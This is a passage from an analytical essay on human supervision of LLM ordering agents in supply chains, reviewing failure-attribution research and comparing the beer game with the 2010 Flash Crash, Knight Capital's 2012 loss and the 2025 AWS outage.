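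By this method, at least 60% of people benefited for one product, 30% for another and 36% for the third. The average benefit to an individual was clearly above zero only for the first product.

This was a mild test of whether supervisors correct the same shortage twice. The participants' orders couldn't exhaust a supplier's stock or change later demand. Unmet demand was lost, whereas in the beer game it adds to a backlog that remains until the beer arrives. The results show that a person with the final say can help, but they don't show whether someone who had just increased an order held back in the next period.

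Research on forecasting also suggests that it matters why people overrule a program. Baek and colleagues cite 2009 work by Fildes and others on demand forecasts at four companies, where small manual adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate and large ones to improve them. This is probably because planners make large changes when they know of something specific, such as a sales promotion, and small ones when they are only tinkering.

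Small changes to a forecast can also disturb orders. Suppose customers buy eight cases a week, delivery takes four weeks, and the agent's target is the expected demand over those four weeks. A planner raises the forecast to nine cases one week and changes it back the next. The target rises by four cases and then falls by four, so the agent orders 12 cases and then four, although customers bought eight in both weeks. The supplier then has to interpret a swing in orders caused by a one-case change in the forecast.

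### A supervisor who approves everything

Trumpler and colleagues added a simulated user to the beer game, with LLM agents at all four stages. They gave the agents instructions at five levels of independence, ranging from one where the user drives every decision to one where the user only watches. They varied the level at one stage at a time, across 240 games. The agents could ask the user for approval, which the code simulating the user always gave.

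Trumpler and colleagues measured each agent's independence with this score:

autonomy = w₁ × share of tasks the agent created itself + w₂ × (1 − share of tasks on which it consulted the user)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. A one-point increase in the score went with a fall of about €211 in the distributor's costs (p = 0.028) and a rise of about €68 in the retailer's (p = 0.018). The score had no clear effect on the wholesaler's or factory's costs. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that agents close to the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight.

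The experiment can't support that advice, because the user never changed an order. Any effect must have come from the instructions and from how the agents behaved when they asked for approval. The evidence for separate effects at the retailer and distributor is also weak. With four stages to test, a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and neither result meets that threshold. The games lasted only ten weeks and beer took at least four weeks to arrive, so nothing an agent ordered after week 6 could arrive before the game ended.

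The setup shows why a firm shouldn't measure human control by counting approvals. An agent that asks about every order and always gets approval will have a lower autonomy score than one that never asks, even if both place the same orders. A firm would learn more by recording how often people change an order and whether the change helps.

### Which agent caused the failure?

A person who oversees a whole chain has much better records than a player does, so they should in principle find it easier to identify the cause of a failure instead of blaming the customers. Researchers call this task failure attribution and have studied how well people and LLMs do it in other multi-agent systems.

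Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which LLM agents worked together to answer questions, for example by searching the web. For each failure, three experts named the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. This took them 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automated method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time.

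More complete records make it easier to trace a failure to the agent and step that caused it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs both the information each agent had received and what it had written. The LLMs named the right agent in 65.9% of 220 failures and the right step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, the figures were about 54% and 17%.

The higher figures come from tests in which the LLM was given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step. A supply chain supervisor usually lacks such an answer too, because nobody knows for certain what the right orders would have been.

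Low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the LLMs reason badly, because many failures have no single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently examined 289 runs disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. LLMs that were asked several times gave answers covering much of the same range as the experts'. The paper concludes that earlier tests made LLMs look worse than they are by accepting only one answer.

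Newer models don't always agree with each other either. In *ReCast* (2026), three LLMs (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) looked for the root cause of each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 51% of the failures, and two of the three agreed on another 23%. The remaining quarter needed manual review.

Finding the cause of a failure is much easier with one agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its test because current methods already find the cause in nearly all of them. It also keeps only failures that contain a single error, which excludes the kind of failure a supply chain is most likely to produce.

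A high score can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always blames the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. In their own tests, an LLM agent served simulated airline and shop customers. It usually failed by giving up, and by convention the label for such a failure goes on a step near the end. When they replayed 596 failures, only 66 had a step after which success was no longer possible.

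In a supply chain, any of several corrections can prevent the same failure. In Long and colleagues' simplified model, a retailer that sets its target one case too high raises the factory's order from eight cases to 12.1. If a supervisor counts any factory order above 11 as a failure, correcting the retailer's target would have prevented this one. Keeping the forecast fixed at any one of the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory would also have prevented it, by lowering the factory's order to 10.6.

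If a routine forecast update can count as a mistake, all four stages meet Zhang and colleagues' test, and their rule makes the retailer responsible because it acted first. A supervisor looking for the largest order would pick the factory instead. Chen and colleagues hold a later agent responsible if its job was to catch the error and it missed it. In a firm where a person approves every order, their rule would make the supervisor responsible.

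According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), current methods tend to treat later symptoms as root causes and to miss the combined effect of several small errors. A supervisor who blames the factory because its orders swing most would make both mistakes.

These studies show that the cause is hard to find, so a supervisor's assumptions could easily affect which agent they blame. The studies don't show what those assumptions are. An expert who picks the wrong agent may be choosing at random, or may prefer the agent with the most dramatic output. Only that preference would support the prediction about blame, and we can't tell the two apart from accuracy figures alone.

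### Forecasts and approval tests

There is even less evidence about what supervisors would ask for. In Baek and colleagues' experiment, participants who gave written guidance often told the agent about recent changes in demand or the time of year. This was sensible because demand kept changing and there were no other stages. The experiment doesn't show whether the same people would still focus on demand if the agents' own orders were causing the swings.

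There is already good reason to think that testing an ordering agent alone is a poor basis for approving it for use in a supply chain. In Jiang and colleagues' mixed teams, for example, a better agent usually lowered its own costs but raised the team's costs.

Four agents that each look harmless can also fail together. In Long and colleagues' simplified model, small errors at each stage gave the factory's orders a standard deviation of at least 7.5 cases. A supervisor who tested any one of those agents alone, with steady incoming orders, would measure a standard deviation of only about 1.4 cases.

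How accurately software detects an agent's failures can also depend on which model the agent is dealing with. Naagarajan and Streif tested a monitor that looks for failures by comparing the text of a run with the text of successful runs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a different model did. A second monitor, which read the agent's internal calculations instead of the text, scored 0.781 and 0.810, but a firm can use this kind only if it has access to the model's internals.

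One test of the whole chain isn't enough, because LLM agents behave differently from run to run. If a chain fails badly in one run out of ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. That chance falls to about 35% with ten runs and 4% with 30. Even 30 good runs are weak evidence of how the chain will behave after another firm switches to a new model.

These studies don't test the other part of the prediction, which is about people. Supervisors might well understand that an agent needs to be tested with its partners but have no way to do so, because the partners belong to other firms. In that case, their approval of the agent wouldn't show that they had misunderstood the system.

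### A direct test

Nobody appears to have put people in charge of a chain of LLM ordering agents and recorded what they do. The beer game would suit such an experiment well. Some participants could supervise a single stage and others the whole chain, and all of them could overrule orders or change targets at any time.

To test for repeated intervention, the experiment would need two kinds of shortage that look the same at first, one in which beer is on its way and will arrive and one in which it has been lost. Supervisors who wait for the delivery date would intervene mainly when the beer is lost, while those who neglect the supply line would intervene early in both cases.

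After the game, and before seeing the true pattern of customer demand, participants could divide responsibility between the customers, each agent and themselves. The researchers could compare these answers with replays in which they correct one agent or cancel one of the participant's changes. They could also ask participants to choose one kind of help for the next game, such as a better forecast, a display of everything on order or a trial run of the whole chain.

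The experiment would have to be fairly large, because the costs of unsupervised agents vary so much. With GPT-5 mini, the standard deviation of costs was 45% of the average. If supervision left that variation unchanged, the researchers would need about 80 games with a supervisor and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in cost. With a model as consistent as Qwen-3 4B, they would need about 27 of each.

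## Does the same pattern appear in algorithmic trading and cloud computing?

People already supervise interacting programs in financial markets and data centres, and some of the failures there are documented in detail. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty program. On 19 and 20 October 2025 an outage hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power.

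Knight's failure began with one firm's program, not a chain, so it matters here mainly for how the staff responded. The other two have parts that roughly correspond to those of the beer game:

| | Beer game | Flash Crash | AWS outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Beer on hand | Contracts a trader holds | Servers ready for work |
| Delay | Four weeks | Seconds to a minute or so, in the information traders use | Minutes to hours |
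| Supply line | Beer on order | None for a completed trade | Servers started but not yet connected, and jobs in a queue |
| Feedback | Orders empty the supplier's stockroom | Trades change the prices and volume that other programs react to | Failed jobs rejoin the queue |

Algorithmic trading resembles the beer game less closely than cloud computing does. A trader who buys a contract owns it at once, so there is no supply line to forget. Traders also compete, whereas a beer game team shares its costs, and a trader who stops buying in a falling market may be acting sensibly. In both, though, each participant reacts to changes the others have made. A trading program can't determine from rising volume how much of the trading comes from people who want to own shares, just as a wholesaler can't tell how much of an order is customer demand.

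### The Flash Crash

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000, and the E-mini traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash in September 2010. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes that report at length and adds an analysis of every E-mini trade over four days.

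At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, in an already unsettled market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also includes trades between people who don't want to keep what they buy. Suppose the program sells 100 contracts, and they change hands ten times in the next minute, counting the first sale. Volume is 1,000 contracts, so the program sells another 90, although nobody has yet bought any to keep.

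As with the Amazon booksellers, the outcome depends on the loop gain, which here is 9% times the number of times each contract changes hands. If each contract changes hands ten times, the gain is 0.9 and the selling gradually fades, but at 12 times the gain is 1.08 and the selling keeps growing. Much of the real volume was unrelated to the program, so this arithmetic shows how the loop could work but not how strong it was.

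FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report on 14 seconds of the crash, starting at 2:45:13. In that time, high-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. One of their lessons, reprinted in the blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), was that high volume isn't a reliable sign that a market can absorb more trades.

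Kirilenko and colleagues classified only 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for about a third of trading volume in the three days before the crash, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. When their holdings grew, they soon sold some, which helps to explain why the contracts kept moving. In keeping their holdings small, they resembled a beer game player with a very low stock target, except that they could also sell the surplus.

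Another group, which the researchers call market makers, also bought and sold all day but traded less often. Together they never held more than about 1,500 contracts. As prices fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, far more than the market makers and the more frequent traders were willing to hold.

Other traders bought most of the difference. Many of them were probably doing arbitrage, buying E-minis while selling the corresponding shares to profit from the gap between the two prices. This carried the fall from the futures market into the stock market. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 E-minis, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

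The high-frequency traders don't seem to have changed their behavior as prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings and changes in price did not differ significantly from the previous three days. Shortly before the low point, the traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. Trading that does little harm on an ordinary day may therefore have made this fall worse.

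It is harder to say how much high-frequency traders worsened the crash. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had contributed to it but not caused it. The published version makes the narrower claim that the traders' pattern of trading didn't change. Not finding a change doesn't prove there was none, especially since trading programs can act many times a second.

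The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in 23 minutes. Some individual shares moved far more. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

### The argument over the cause

The trading industry disagreed about what caused the flash crash. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* describes a conference where most participants doubted that one sale of 75,000 contracts could have caused it. They blamed the mutual fund's algorithm, the high-frequency traders and market makers who stopped trading, the brokers, and small investors whose automatic sell orders flooded the market, and one trader blamed the media.

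This sounds like the discussion after a beer game, except that beer game players mostly blame customers, who are outside the team, while these people mostly blamed others in the market. They had better grounds, since no news that day explained such a sudden fall and recovery. This account is also one journalist's impression of one conference. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, thought it was a mistake to look for a single culprit. In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), he pointed to bad economic news from Europe, a shortage of buyers, the large sale and the arbitrage that spread the disruption.

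In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice alleged that "spoofing" by Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, had also contributed to the crash. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they go through. According to the government, Sarao's large sell orders made it look as if many people wanted to sell.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested this claim in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, using records of E-mini orders timed to the millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade. They confirmed that sell orders far from the current price had built up in the hour before the crash, as the accusation implied. But on the days they studied, such orders had little or no relationship with later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and found the official account of a large sale in a nervous market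 consistent with the data.

They couldn't rule him out completely, because his orders could still have mattered if some programs stopped buying when they saw distant sell orders. Nobody outside the firms knows what those programs did. Aldrich and colleagues point out that any of millions of actions that day might have triggered the market's fall.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer a different explanation. They argue that arbitrage between markets broke down, so the seller could reach only the buyers in the market where it was selling, though they call their evidence suggestive. Chilton, by contrast, emphasised that arbitrage spread the trouble. These accounts could both be true at different moments. Arbitrage could have carried the first wave of selling into shares and then stopped just as the futures market ran out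 of buyers.

These explanations are compatible, so there may be no single program that was responsible. The same difficulty arises in a supply chain when correcting any one of several agents would have prevented the failure.

### What a five-second halt can do

The E-mini stopped falling when the exchange's computers halted trading at 2:45:28. The halt works as follows:

1. Many traders leave "stop orders", which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In a falling market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to set off the next.
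2. Before carrying out such a series of orders, the exchange's program checks how far they would move the price. If they would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the program pauses trading.
3. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. For the E-mini, it lasted five seconds.
4. The exchange then holds an auction, as it does at the start of each day, to find a new starting price. Normal trading resumes from there.

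The five-second pause in E-mini trading was long for programs that react in thousandths of a second, but hardly long enough for a person to work out what had happened. If everyone in the beer game stopped ordering for four weeks, the beer already on its way would arrive and players could see how much they really had. E-mini traders had no deliveries to wait for, but the pause gave buyers time to place orders before the next sale.

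Prices began to recover almost immediately after the halt, even though the mutual fund's program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. This timing is the main evidence that the halt worked. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues recommended using short pauses more often, based partly on a theoretical model in which traders are better off if the market makes them offer to buy and sell at the same time.

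Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since the start of the crash. At about the moment prices started to recover, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reporting system began to label the trades as late. Traders may have stopped buying because they couldn't trust the prices they saw, and come back when they could tell from the labels which prices were old.

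The researchers call this idea preliminary. Heavy trading could have caused the delays, which would make them a symptom of the crash. The late reports may also have been labeled only because the halt gave the system time to catch up, in which case the market needed both the halt and the labels. We can't tell which explanation is right from one crash. A better test would compare many sharp falls, some just large enough to trigger a halt and others just too small.

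The halt also protected only one market. More than three minutes after the E-mini resumed trading, Accenture's shares fell to one cent. A halt in one market can even move the problem to another, if traders who can't sell futures sell shares instead.

### If traders share a model

The official lesson of the 2010 flash crash concerned how a program carrying out a large sale interacts with the programs trading around it. Rostin Behnam, a CFTC commissioner, repeated it ten years later in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. He said that disturbances related to automated trading had become more frequent, and cited reports that the amount of data generated by trading in one interest-rate future, the Eurodollar, rose tenfold in the autumn of 2019.

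The mix of traders matters as well as their number. Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market in which the likelihood of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders, who use up other people's offers, to slower traders, who judge what the shares are worth. Once the slower traders leave, prices can move away from that value for a while. The researchers built the model to reproduce a past crash, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how often it operates.

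Language models would add a further problem if many traders used the same one, because they might all make the same mistake at once. Suppose that 16 traders each sell too much or too little, and that each one's error has a standard deviation of 100 contracts. The errors in their total sales depend on how closely the individual errors are correlated:

| Correlation between traders' errors | Standard deviation of the total |
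|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 400 contracts |
| 0.1 | 632 |
| 0.5 | 1,166 |
| 1 (identical) | 1,600 |

At the low point of the Flash Crash, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts. The market could then have absorbed a typical error in the first row, but not one in the last two rows.

In Long and colleagues' supply chain experiments, a model's orders varied randomly between runs, which suggests that copies of it would act less alike in a market. But extreme orders still occurred when orders were chosen by a vote among 100 answers, which suggests that copies share some of their mistakes. The Flash Crash is not evidence of which effect would be stronger, because it happened years before traders could use these models.

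### Knight Capital removes the wrong program

Knight sent its customers' share orders to the exchanges through an automated system on eight servers. If a customer wanted more shares than one seller offered, the system split the order into smaller ones. An old part of the program, called Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold for the customer and stopped when the order was complete.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the system and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked that all eight had it.

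When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders had already been filled. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades per order.

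Power Peg's fault was worse than ignoring a supply line, because it also ignored the shares that had already arrived. A beer game player with a supply-line weight of zero stops ordering when the beer arrives, but nothing in Power Peg made it stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information didn't reach the program sending them.

While the orders were still going out, the technology team tried to find the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then had only Power Peg to respond to the signal, so they began sending the same erroneous orders as the eighth.

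The SEC doesn't explain why the staff removed the new code, but undoing the latest change is a natural response when a system has just failed. It would have been the right one if the new code had been faulty. The staff acted on a wrong diagnosis under pressure, and their attempted repair spread the fault. The cost of this decision is unknown because the SEC doesn't say when they removed the code or how much of the loss followed.

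Knight's staff also had poor information. Before the market opened, the system sent 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't normally read these messages, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff could see an unusually large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account combined trades from several sources.

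That account had a limit of $2 million. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit, because the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Some of Knight's other limits left out orders it had sent but not yet completed, so it had neglected a kind of supply line in its controls as well.

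Comparing the orders entering the system with those leaving it would have revealed the problem. Staff could then have disconnected the system before looking for the cause. The SEC found that Knight had neither this check nor clear guidance on when to disconnect. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying these findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a rule on controlling access to markets.

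The case fits the prediction that supervisors will blame the wrong part of a system, but it's only one case, and regulators investigated it because it went so badly. Firms that diagnosed the problem correctly in time would have avoided a loss of this kind, so regulators would have had no such loss to investigate.

### The AWS outage

The AWS outage is closer to the beer game because its delays were long enough for automated processes to act on work that others had started but not finished. The details come from AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which covers its computing region in northern Virginia.

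The trouble started with a record of network addresses. Computers need this record to find DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program regularly writes a new plan for the addresses, and three copies of a second program, working independently, put the plans into effect. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, two of these copies collided:

1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusual delays.
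2. Meanwhile, the second copy put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old plans.
3. The first copy finally applied its plan, which by now was very old, over the newer one. Its earlier check was out of date.
4. The second copy's clean-up deleted that old plan, although it was now in use. This removed every address for the database.

Each step makes sense on its own. Checking before acting is a good precaution only if nothing important changes in between. The automation couldn't repair the empty record, so engineers had to do it by hand. They identified the source of the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

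For most of the affected services, this didn't end the outage:

| | Trouble began | Trouble ended |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. | 2:40 a.m. |
| Starting new virtual servers | 11:48 p.m. | 1:50 p.m. |
| Load balancers, which share out traffic between servers | 5:30 a.m. | 2:09 p.m. |
| Some data-analysis clusters | 11:47 p.m. | 4:05 a.m. the next day |

The last clusters to recover were down for about ten times as long as the database. The load balancers' problems began almost three hours after the database had recovered, much as the factory in the beer game has its worst weeks long after customer demand has settled.

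### Jobs that timed out

AWS runs its customers' virtual servers on many physical machines. A management program needs DynamoDB to check in with each machine every few minutes. During the database failure these checks failed, and AWS gradually lost the ability to start new virtual servers on the machines. When the database came back, the program tried to re-establish contact with all the machines, but there were so many that its attempts timed out before it could finish, and it added new attempts to the queue.

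A simplified example shows how this can go on indefinitely. Suppose a program can complete 100 jobs a minute and takes them in order. After waiting five minutes, a job expires and is resubmitted at the end of the queue, but the expired job stays in its place and still takes time to process. If 2,000 jobs arrive at once, the program completes 500 in the first five minutes. The other 1,500 expire and are resubmitted. The program needs 15 minutes to get through the expired jobs, and by then the resubmitted ones have expired too. It never completes another job on time, although it is working at full speed.

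If somebody clears the queue and lets in only 100 jobs a minute, the program finishes the remaining 1,500 in 15 minutes. AWS's engineers did much the same, though they had no established procedure and tried several other measures first. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the management program, which emptied its queues. By 5:28 the program was back in contact with every machine.

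A beer game player who orders again because the beer is late makes a similar mistake, but the extra orders eventually arrive and cause a glut. On AWS, the repeated attempts interfered with each other, so the shortage persisted and there was no later surplus to restore the system.

### Servers that weren't ready

The recovery then caused the next problem. AWS could start virtual servers again, but each one needed network settings before it could communicate, and a large backlog of settings had built up. New servers were therefore unusable for some time after they started.

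Another automated system put these servers into service too early. In beer game terms, it counted beer on order as beer in the stockroom, like the vending machine agent that tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived. Health checks, which test whether equipment is responding, then failed even when the equipment was working. The system removed that equipment from service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and removed it again when another failed.

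This switching put more load on the health checks and delayed them. The delays triggered another safety mechanism, which was designed to protect customers from broken equipment. It moved traffic away from whole groups of equipment, including equipment that still worked, and left some customers with too little capacity to handle their traffic.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 the engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought all the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., after the supply of new servers had recovered.

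The AWS engineers did better than the prediction of repeated intervention suggests. The measures that worked reduced the automation's activity instead of adding another correction. But AWS doesn't describe the earlier attempts that failed, and a company has reasons to present its staff's decisions favourably. The engineers also had hours to respond and knew that the database had failed, while Knight's staff had 45 minutes and a misleading clue.

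AWS switched off its address-planning automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also announced limits on two of the processes that had prolonged the outage. One restricts how much equipment a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which is like lowering the adjustment rate α. The other slows the intake of new work based on how much is already waiting, so it takes the supply line into account.
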